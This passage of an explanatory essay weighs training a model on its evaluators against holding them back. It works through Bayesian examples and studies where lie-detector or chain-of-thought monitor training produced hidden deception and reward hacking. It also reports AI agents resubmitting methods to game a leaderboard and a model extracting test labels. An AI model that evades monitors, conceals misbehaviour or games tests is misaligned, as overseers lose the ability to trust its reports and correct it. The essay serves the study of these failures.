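| Also pass a second, independent test | 81 | 9 | 90% |

Keeping proxies for testing requires extra training. Only 18 per cent of models pass the first test, so the developer needs five or six training runs on average to get a model that passes. With two tests, it needs about 11.

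If the developer instead penalises failures during training, MacDermott expects the share of aligned models to stay at about 10 per cent. The small change that gets a misaligned model past the test is the easiest way to avoid the penalty, so training makes that change and leaves the model's aims as they were. Nearly every model then passes, so the developer can't use a pass to tell which models are aligned. The 50 per cent figure follows arithmetically from the assumptions, but the 10 per cent figure is a prediction about what training would do.

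The tax company could face the same choice with an honesty test made up of questions about sections of the tax code that don't exist. An honest model says it can't find them. If the company compares ten finished models, those that pass probably have some general tendency to admit ignorance. If it trains a model on these questions, the model may learn only to recognise implausible section numbers, and still bluff about real sections it doesn't know. This is the causal mechanism from Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, because training produces the sign of honesty without its usual cause.

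Developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, which gradually makes a held-out test less reliable. But a handful of pass-or-fail decisions still reduces its reliability far less than thousands of training steps that each move the parameters towards a pass.

### When training on the test is better

MacDermott's comparison assumes that training on the test leaves the share of aligned models unchanged. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this:

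odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

A base rate of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the held-out test. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50 per cent. Training on the test usually makes it less informative, which lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also make more models aligned, which raises the base rate.

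| Use of the test | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trained on, with no effect on aims | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Trained on, with a large effect on aims | 40% | 3 | 67% |
| Trained on, with a small effect on aims | 20% | 2 | 33% |

In the third row, training gives the better result even though it makes the test three times less informative. It may also save money, because if 99 per cent of aligned models and 33 per cent of misaligned ones now pass, the developer needs fewer than two runs on average. A developer that can afford only one run has particular reason to care about the base rate, because it may be under pressure to release the model even if the model fails the test.

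Training on a bad test can also push the likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose a test asks the model to list the mistakes in its own work and penalises long lists. An honest model with a few faults will fail more often than a model that never admits any. If 10 per cent of models are aligned and misaligned models are twice as likely to pass, only about 5 per cent of the models that pass will be aligned. The developer would do better to keep the first model it trains, whether or not it passes.

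Timing may matter as well. A weak model may not be able to fake a good answer, so rewarding honesty early in training could shape its aims, while the same reward could teach a more capable model to pretend. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and the rates in the table are invented. A developer that has trained on a test can't use that test to find out which row of the table it is in, because the pass rate would be high whether training had made the models aligned or merely taught them to pass. The developer needs a different evaluator to distinguish the two.

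### What repeated failures mean

The calculation for the held-out test also assumes that training attempts succeed or fail independently. This is unrealistic, because the same team usually designs all the attempts and runs them on similar models and data. If one attempt fails for a reason that affects them all, the next will probably fail too.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its general approach is sound. If it is, half its runs produce an aligned model, and if it isn't, none do. The average chance that a run produces an aligned model is still 10 per cent, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. But each failure makes it less likely that the approach is sound, so the chance that the first model to pass is aligned falls to 37 per cent if it passes on the second attempt, 25 per cent on the third and 6 per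 cent on the sixth.

A developer that keeps training models until one passes will end up with an aligned model 18 per cent of the time. If the approach is unsound, every model is misaligned, but one in ten passes anyway, so the developer will eventually release a misaligned one. It should therefore decide before the first run how many failures it will accept before changing its approach. It can also use the failures to learn which ideas to drop, preferably in small runs whose models it never intended to release.

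### Selecting for what the monitor misses

A *monitor* is an evaluator that looks for misbehaviour in a model's answers, reasoning or *activations* (the numbers the network computes while producing an answer). *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* considers a monitor for scheming, in which a misaligned model hides its aims. The post divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers that the monitor can detect, and strong schemers that it can't.

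Suppose the chances of getting an aligned model, a weak schemer and a strong schemer are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If training against the monitor removes the weak schemers and does nothing else, the chance of an aligned model rises to 86 per cent and that of a strong schemer to 14 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of schemer is. A developer can catch a weak schemer and so may be able to contain it, but a strong schemer might do irreparable harm.

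Discarding failures has the same drawback. A commenter on the post points out that restarting training whenever the monitor catches a schemer is the kind of filter the post describes. In MacDermott's example, the chance that a model is misaligned but able to pass the test is 9 per cent for the first model trained and 50 per cent for a model that the developer keeps. His comparison treats all misaligned models as equally bad, so it doesn't count this increase against discarding.

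Training may of course do more than filter. Let R be the factor by which it multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The chance of a strong schemer then stays the same or falls if and only if

R ≥ 1 + (chance of a weak schemer / chance of an aligned model)

In the example, R must be at least 1.5. If weak schemers made up 60 per cent and aligned models 30 per cent, R would have to be at least 3. So the more often the monitor catches schemers among separately trained models, the more cautious the developer should be about training against it. More examples of bad behaviour make it clearer what the developer doesn't want, but they also show in more detail which failures the monitor can detect.

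The post allows for exceptions. A developer about to hand important decisions to a model might accept a higher chance that it is a strong schemer in return for a higher chance that it is aligned. The discussion also includes a case for training on whatever the monitor finds when faults are common but individually minor, such as deliberately poor effort, because seeing the same failure repeatedly is of little use.

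Nobody can observe R directly. The post suggests building several monitors with unrelated errors, training against some and testing with the others, but concedes that the result might not hold for behaviour that none of the monitors cover. A commenter doubts that anyone can yet find enough monitors with unrelated errors to try it.

### The disagreement over monitors

Some writers want to keep all such monitors out of training. In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that penalising thoughts a detector flags as unaligned partly favours thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived at it or on the tools that reveal this. *Should We Train Against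 (CoT) Monitors?* quotes both and also describes John Wentworth's more radical position. Wentworth thinks training on outputs has the same fault, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. He would rather learn how a network represents concepts and then write the intended goal directly into the network.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects a general ban on training on a model's internals. He argues that all alignment training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason why training on outputs should be acceptable but training on internals should not. Whether it is acceptable depends on facts that researchers haven't established yet. Internals may also make it easier to specify some things a developer cares about, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training.

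Another researcher, Bronson Schoen, replied that developers need to have a detector left over. If a developer trains on outputs, it can still check the model's reasoning, and if the reasoning is unreliable, it can check the activations. But if it trains on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, it has nothing deeper to check. Schoen also fears that companies will assume a method is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, so training against one simple classifier may leave others working.

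The essay takes a position close to Nanda's. It tentatively proposes that developers train on some proxies for good behaviour, perhaps many, and hold others back. It adds that training on all of them might even be reasonable if they were diverse enough. A commenter objected that a developer would then have no way to know whether it had produced good behaviour or hidden bad behaviour. That objection seems decisive against training on every proxy, because the developer would need a test to find out whether the proxies were diverse enough. The objection leaves open which proxies to hold back.

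### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran an informative experiment on this question at the research organisation FAR.AI. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

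Their detector was a simple classifier that read a language model's activations. They trained it on 5 per cent of the examples, for which they assumed the developer had paid for expert labels, and it then helped to label the rest. The simulated labellers gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so they preferred lies to the truth unless the detector caught them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they would choose an undetected lie over the truth 73 per cent of the time and a detected lie 12 per cent of the time. The paper gives 5 per cent for a detected lie, which doesn't match its point values.

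Cundy and Gleave then trained language models on these preferences, mostly Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used GRPO, in which the policy writes new answers throughout training, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns only from the existing pairs. The detector influenced only the labels, and GPT-4o later judged how often the policies lied. The results below are from three policies tested on the same 100 prompts.

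| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75 per cent of lies. Below that level, the policy lied in more than 85 per cent of its answers, and the training detector missed nearly all of those lies. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25 per cent at realistic levels of accuracy.

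The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty brought deception towards zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers. At about 90 per cent detection, the penalty made much less difference. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty did no more than early stopping. That may be enough here, because the starting model had already been trained to be honest and the penalty keeps the policy near it.

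In every version of the experiment, the labels still favoured lies that the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave think that an accurate detector produced honest policies because so few undetected lies remained that the reward model didn't learn to reward them. DPO seems to have worked because the policy never tried out its own answers, so it had little chance to discover which lies went undetected. The policies' honesty therefore depended partly on the optimiser being too weak to find the highest-scoring behaviour. With a more powerful reward model, GRPO policies generally lied more at the same level of detection.

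It's unclear what this means for larger models. They might learn to exploit a detector's errors from fewer examples, but detectors became more accurate as models grew. Deception showed no clear trend across the three sizes that Cundy and Gleave tried, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The thresholds come from a single dataset, with simulated labellers and test questions much like the training questions, so a developer shouldn't treat 90 per cent detection as a general safety limit. The experiment also didn't measure how useful the answers were, and methods like DPO usually produce somewhat weaker models than methods like GRPO.

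The detector was still somewhat useful on the deceptive GRPO policy. Many of the policy's lies scored below the labelling threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who use a detector in labelling choose one that catches more than 90 per cent of lies. They also recommend a training method with little exploration, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

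### Training that affects a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out a *chain of thought* (CoT), a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour, so it is valuable to keep for testing rather than train on. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found evidence of reward hacking in its reasoning. The model went on hacking, but its reasoning no longer made this obvious.

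The monitor in that experiment could read the model's reasoning but not its actions, because Baker and colleagues wanted to study pressure on the reasoning alone. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports Josh Levy's objection that this restriction made concealment the easiest response. If the monitor had also seen the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the hack in both the reasoning and the code. The objection is a reason to repeat the experiment with a monitor that sees both, but it doesn't show what the result would be.

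A framework from Google DeepMind may explain when the danger arises. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues divide the reward into one part for the final output and one for the reasoning, and classify how the two relate before training starts. They are in conflict if reasoning that scores well makes it harder to produce an output that scores well. Suppose customers' ratings reward the tax model for promising refunds, and a monitor penalises it for planning to please the customer. The model can satisfy both by promising the refund without mentioning its motive in its reasoning. If the company rewarded the reasoning only for being in plain English, the two parts would be largely independent.

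Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that conflicting rewards would make reasoning less useful for monitoring, that unrelated rewards would have no effect and that aligned rewards would make it more useful. Their experiments confirmed the first prediction and also showed that conflicting rewards are hard to optimise. A developer could use these three categories to decide which signals are safe to add, but only if it can tell in advance what the output reward encourages. Developers don't always manage this; in April 2025, OpenAI didn't foresee how strongly its rewards would favour flattery.

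Training only against monitors that see just the outputs, as OpenAI's researchers proposed after their 2025 experiment, doesn't fully protect the reasoning either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, finds that this can still make reasoning less informative. One cause is that a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and start to write safe-looking reasoning too. The other is that the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to answers that score well, training reinforces that reasoning even though no evaluator has read it. The paper offers a remedy for each cause, but training can change what an evaluator reads even when that evaluator's scores aren't used in training.

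Other experiments have had more encouraging results. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws into code without alerting monitors. When a single monitor checked either the code or the reasoning, the model's reasoning helped it succeed. When Anthropic trained it against both monitors, reasoning no longer improved its success rate unless the reasoning monitor noticed. FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* used programming tasks in which models learn to cheat on tests, and deception detectors built for other kinds of text. Concealment emerged, but a strong KL penalty combined with a large enough detector penalty produced honest policies. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes these results as some evidence that strong and varied monitors may be safe to train on.

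The experiments make a universal rule hard to defend. Policies concealed misbehaviour when the rest of the reward encouraged it, the monitor missed a good share of it and the policy was free to explore, but they were honest when honesty was easier to learn than evasion. In all of these experiments, the researchers could check for misbehaviour independently of the monitor they trained against, which a company that trains against its only detector cannot do. Cundy and Gleave, for example, knew from the background information which answers were lies.

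### How separate must a held-out evaluator be?

Keeping an evaluator's scores out of training doesn't help much if that evaluator makes the same mistakes as the ones used in training. In MacDermott's example, a second test raises the share of aligned models from 50 to 90 per cent because only one in ten of the misaligned models that passed the first test also passes the second. If the tests had similar blind spots and half of those misaligned models passed the second, then of the 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models that passed the first test, 81 and 45 would get through, and the share of aligned models would be only 64 per cent.

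When a test evaluator shares the training evaluator's errors, training makes the problem worse, because it increases whatever behaviour the training evaluator wrongly rewards. OpenAI's A/B tests had this weakness in April 2025, since they counted the same thumbs-up clicks that training had rewarded.

Training on part of a test and holding out the rest does little to show whether a model has learned to be honest. A company might write 1,000 questions about invented sections of the tax code, train on 800 and keep 200 for testing. Failing the 200 would show that the model had only memorised answers, but it could pass just by learning to recognise invented sections. A better held-out test would look for honesty in another way, perhaps by asking about a real but ambiguous rule and checking whether the model admits it is unsure.

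When detectors read activations, the one used for testing can be quite similar to the one used for training. Nanda conjectures that a developer who trains against one fixed classifier could probably train a new one afterwards and use it for testing, and he wants researchers to check this. He is more worried about developers who retrain the classifier every hundred steps or so and keep optimising against the latest version. Repeated retraining would probably work better as a training method, but it puts pressure on the model to make the property unreadable by any such classifier.

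Developers can measure how much their monitors overlap by training a small model against one of them and testing whether the others still catch misbehaviour. If misbehaviour becomes rarer and the other monitors still catch most of what remains, they can serve as held-out evaluators. If they start to miss it too, they are too similar to the training monitor to serve that purpose. Someone must independently judge how much misbehaviour is left, so the experiment works best with faults the researchers planted themselves.

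### Dividing the proxies in practice

Leading developers already keep some signals out of parts of training. OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, describes a reinforcement learning stage in which the judge has no access to the chain of thought. Sam Bowman of Anthropic has described a similar practice there. But the separation is incomplete. An earlier stage of OpenAI's method trains the model to imitate examples of reasoning about the rules, and, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Anthropic repeatedly trained on chains of thought by accident. Developers who decide to hold a signal back therefore also need a technical check that training code can't read it.

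Some developers also train on internals deliberately. The interpretability company Goodfire has built a detector that identifies hallucinations from a model's activations, and uses it both to steer the model while it runs and as a source of reward, as two of its researchers explained on The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. A hallucination detector seems a better candidate for training than a scheming detector because developers have few other ways to find a hidden aim, but can check many factual claims against outside sources. Those checks can show whether the model has become more accurate or has merely learned to avoid the detector.

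The same reasoning suggests that the tax company should train on the program that checks figures and on a judge that verifies whether each cited section supports the answer. The easiest way to satisfy these two checks is usually to give a better answer, and the accountants can catch what the checks miss. The company should hold back the accountants' panel, at least one judge from an unrelated model family, and any monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs of deception, because these would be hard to replace if training compromised them.

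If a held-out evaluator finds a fault, the company has alternatives to penalising it. It can remove the opportunity, for example by correcting a verifier that gives full marks to invented working, or leave the affected answers out of the training data. It could also ask a judge to describe the fault in general terms, then train the model to reason about the principle the fault violated. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* predicts that such training will encourage concealment less than a direct penalty does, but reports no experiment comparing them. Leaving out bad examples isn't always enough. The essay cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model trained on another model's outputs still learned to hack rewards after the researchers had filtered out the visible hacks.

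All these responses use information from the held-out evaluator, some more than others. Correcting a faulty verifier uses only a single fact about that fault, while training on the panel's verdicts steers the model toward everything the panel rewards, including its mistakes. A company that trains on the verdicts should have a replacement for the panel ready before it starts.

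## How far can a held-out score be trusted after many candidates have been compared on it?

The more candidates a developer compares on a held-out evaluator, the more likely the best score is partly due to luck. The scores become even less reliable if the developer also uses them to decide what to try next.

### The winner's curse

Suppose the tax company tests 20 versions of its model on 400 questions each, and every version would answer 80 per cent of such questions correctly in the long run. A score based on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 83.7 per cent on average, although it is no better than the rest.

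Choosing the highest of several estimates favours those that err upwards, so the decision-maker will be disappointed on average even if every estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It is a general version of what economists call the winner's curse, after auctions in which the firm that most overestimates an oil field wins the right to drill it.

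The effect also weakens release rules. Suppose the company releases any model that scores at least 83.

| Versions tested | Average overstatement by the best score | Chance that at least one reaches 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 7% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 29% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 75% |
| 150 | 5.3 points | over 99% |

The top scorer is still the best choice. If the versions' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 20 scores will be about 5.3 points above average, and the shrinkage formula for noisy proxies implies that half of that lead is real. The company can measure the winner's quality without this bias by testing it once more on fresh questions.

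The table assumes independent errors, but versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. Shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together, so it gives none of them an advantage. If the errors have correlation ρ, the overstatement is √(1 − ρ) times as large, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) show that this correlation is easy to get wrong. They tested five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics problems. With all the questions pooled, the correlation between versions was 0.90. But leaderboards often average benchmarks with equal weight, and the smaller benchmark then supplies most of the noise (about 91 per cent here). The correlation of the averaged score was only 0.46,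 so a developer who used the pooled figure would estimate the overstatement at less than half its true size. The correlation also depends on what is treated as the random sample. When Yang and Chen used MMLU's subjects instead of its individual questions, the correlation of the averaged score rose to 0.92.

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a company tried or how correlated the versions' scores are. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each possible correlation, how many undisclosed versions the company could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. A lead over a rival normally needs to be at least 1.64 standard errors to count as significant. If the company chose the best of 27 versions, the threshold rises to as much as 2.9. In their examples, 27 related versions needed the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

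They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead wasn't significant even assuming the company had tried only one version, so hidden selection could change the verdict on only three. That is a reason to ignore small differences in rank, with or without hidden selection.

### When each score guides the next attempt

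Yang and Chen's guarantee covers a fixed set of candidates and does not apply when a developer designs new candidates in response to earlier scores. This practice, called *adaptive reuse*, can inflate a score much faster than comparing a fixed set does.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a test score without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has 400 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given expense is deductible. Someone who knows nothing about tax submits 101 lists of random answers, and each scores about 50 per cent, give or take 2.5 points. The attacker reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50 per cent, which raises the average score to about 52 per cent. The attacker then combines the lists by taking the majority answer to each question, and the combined list scores about 66 per cent.

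Picking the best of the 101 random lists would have given only about 56 per cent. Combining them by majority vote works better because each score gives a little information about the correct answers, and the vote pools it. The overstatement from voting grows at first with the square root of the number of attempts, while the overstatement from picking a winner grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm.

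Honest developers do something similar but milder when they keep changes that raised the score, build on them, and drop changes that lowered it. Some of those rises and falls were luck, so the final model accumulates changes that raised the score by chance.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt proposed a defence for competitions called the Ladder. The organiser chooses a margin, say 3 points, and scores each submission privately. If a submission beats the best published score by at least the margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score and reveals nothing else.

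Most of the 101 random lists would then get the same reply, so the attacker could not tell which to reverse. A score between 0 and 100 can also rise by 3 points at most 33 times, which limits what anyone can learn over a whole competition. Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score stays close to the true quality of the best submission. However, a contestant whose model has improved by one point doesn't find out.

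Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues gave more informative answers in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their method needs two sets of examples from the same source: a training set that the analyst can use freely and a holdout that only a guarding program can read. When the analyst asks how accurate a model is, the program follows these steps.

1. It calculates the model's accuracy on both sets.
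2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training figure.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure, again with noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget has run out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 3 points, if a model scores 86 on the training set and 85 on the holdout, the program returns 86, and the analyst learns only that the model hasn't overfitted. If a model scores 95 and 82, the program returns 82 plus a little noise, which uses up part of the budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that would hardly change if one person's record were different. It keeps the analyst from adapting a model to individual holdout examples. The program can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting.

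Both defences fail if the developer can learn about the test other than through scores. For example, an engineer who reads the wrong answers to diagnose errors learns far more about the test than they could from any score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena rates models using votes from visitors, who enter a prompt and choose between answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few large companies had tested many versions privately and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top rating by about 100 points.

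Companies also had unequal access to the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of it and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7 per cent. Such data helps a company prepare for the test. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and began the study after one of its models seemed to appear in too few contests.

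LMArena's operators rejected the findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Singh and colleagues had submitted two copies of one model to show how much ratings vary, and the operators point out that the copies scored 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of about 20. The intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. The operators also say that any provider may submit as many private versions as capacity allows, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. According to The Decoder, they called it "a positive thing" if pre-release testing helps companies satisfy millions of people's preferences.

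The overlapping intervals show that the ratings behaved as expected, but they don't resolve the complaint about selection, because noise tends to raise the best score from several attempts. A margin of that size implies a standard error of roughly 12 points, so the best of ten identical models would gain about 18 points by luck. Most of the 100 points in the simulation must therefore have come from assumed differences between the versions. On a real leaderboard, such differences might reflect better answers or merely a style that voters like, and the ratings don't show which.

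Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a provider can test at once, for example to three. If every score were published, readers could at least correct for the number of attempts. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena restricts the leaderboard to generally available models and promises a public log of changes in method. That restriction doesn't remove the winner's curse if a provider can test several versions first and release only the one that scores best.

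### The reassuring record of Kaggle and ImageNet

Machine-learning researchers reused public test sets for years, but two studies from 2019 found much less overfitting than the theory allows. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. If they had overfitted their models to the visible part, their scores should have dropped on the hidden part, but the study found little evidence of this.

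Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but the models kept nearly the same order, and a model that beat another on the old test usually beat it by more on the new one. If the drop had come from overfitting to the old test, the latest models should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

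Several features of these cases help explain the results. The ImageNet test had 50,000 photographs, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, so picking the best score gained little from luck. Kaggle's contestants knew that a hidden test would decide the prize. And people submit a limited number of models, most of which are sensible and make similar mistakes.

Tests for language models are often smaller, and with 200 questions the standard error can be 3.5 points. The models' training text may also include the test questions, a problem neither study examined. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence that reusing a test isn't always harmful, but weak evidence about a small test that a developer uses hundreds of times.

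### Searches by AI agents

AI agents can score many candidates on the same test within days. In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model processes). Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agent then shared the result for its teammates to build on and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

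Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a team's best score is "biased upwards" because it is the highest among roughly 150 methods. Some agents deliberately exploited luck by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that a monitor found among 1,601 methods. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

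The study tested the winning methods in stages. The agents had the names of the benchmarks they were optimising for but not the questions, and they had no information that a second, held-out benchmark existed for each fault. The top method from the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a further test that had played no part in the selection. They used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios, converses with the model under test and has a judge rate the worst behaviour. On Petri, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length.

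This is good evidence that the improvements were real, but it is less clear that the agents' later efforts achieved much. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard and got these average ratings on a scale from 1 (safe) to 10.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
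| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winning method did no better than a middling one. Selecting on the benchmarks may have stopped helping by that point, or such small models may have reached their limit. Gains may also have continued, but too slowly to detect with four methods per fault. Luck among the top scores would also flatten the results.

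Fresh questions from the same benchmark wouldn't have revealed every problem. When a team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two related benchmarks it closed 2.0 and −11.9 per cent. The agents had found a method that really worked, but only on the benchmark it was optimised for. Scoring each method by its geometric mean across several benchmarks made such narrow solutions less attractive, because failing on one brings the whole score to zero.

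Selection also affects checks that models must pass. In a longer search on a model with 72 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. The winner passed this check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale, and the 12 methods that scored higher all failed it. A search for the highest score under a limit tends to end right at the limit, where measurement error can decide whether a method passes.

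In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose among them by their Petri results, so Petri was not an independent check here, although it had been for the small models.

### Sealed and rotating tests

The simplest protection is a sealed test that the developer uses once, on the model it has already chosen. When AI agents are involved, technical controls have to enforce the seal. Anthropic reports that it has caught Claude extracting test labels through a remote interface, and in the August study the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data. If a model fails the sealed test and the developer goes back to training, the test has influenced development and is no longer fully held out.

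A developer or outside evaluator that needs results every month has to keep replacing questions. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask what an evaluator should reveal when it doesn't know every task that matters. Suppose a certifier tests tax models on income tax and sales tax but has overlooked inheritance tax. If it publishes its list of tasks, a developer that cares only about its score will ignore inheritance tax. If the certifier instead keeps the list secret and draws a task from it at random, a developer that wrongly thinks inheritance tax might come up has a reason to train for it.

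A score from one random task is very noisy, and drawing more tasks reveals more of the list. Truong and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss to society for a developer that knows all the tasks and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance. If the certifier reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, out of N tasks in total, then

loss ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + N)

where B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on any task. Since the loss can never exceed B anyway, the bound tells us something only while the certifier has revealed fewer than a third as many tasks as exist. With 400 tasks, that takes 33 rounds at 4 tasks a round but only 4 rounds at 32 tasks. The larger sample would cut the standard error by nearly two-thirds.

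Drawing new questions from the same list doesn't solve this, because the developer gradually learns what the list leaves out. The certifier also has to find the gaps, for instance from users' complaints, and fill them. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, built on a benchmark of academic questions, the loss kept growing without such corrections but peaked and then declined with them. Results were worst when the certifier revealed many tasks and corrected the list slowly, which they note is how many benchmarks operate.

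The proposed formula for the best number of tasks per round is hard to use as it stands. If the certifier has 400 tasks, corrects a tenth of its distribution each round and finds a standard deviation of 30 points in scores across tasks, the formula gives about two tasks per round. With two tasks, the standard error would be 21 points, far too large to rank similar models. The formula also weights noise and the developer's narrow preparation equally, but a buyer comparing two models may care much more about noise.

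Secrecy reduces accountability, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. Outsiders can't find wrong answer keys in a test they can't read, or check that the evaluator treated every company alike. The evaluator can restore some openness by publishing questions when it retires them, along with every score and the number of versions each company submitted, but readers would still learn of a faulty question only after it had affected a decision. Replacing questions also makes results harder to compare over time, since even a careful attempt to replicate ImageNet's test lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. To show progress from one edition to the next, the evaluator has to rerun older models on the new questions.

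## How can one measure whether a proxy still tracks its target?

New test questions can show that a model's high score wasn't luck, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. Labeling some outputs and confirming that the better ones score higher isn't enough to rule this out, as the experience of medical researchers shows. They have often relied on this kind of correlation when deciding what to measure in a trial.

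### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it is available sooner. Abnormal heartbeats after a heart attack once looked like a good surrogate for death from heart disease, because patients who had more of them were more likely to die. Some drugs suppressed the abnormal beats, so doctors had reason to expect these drugs to save lives.

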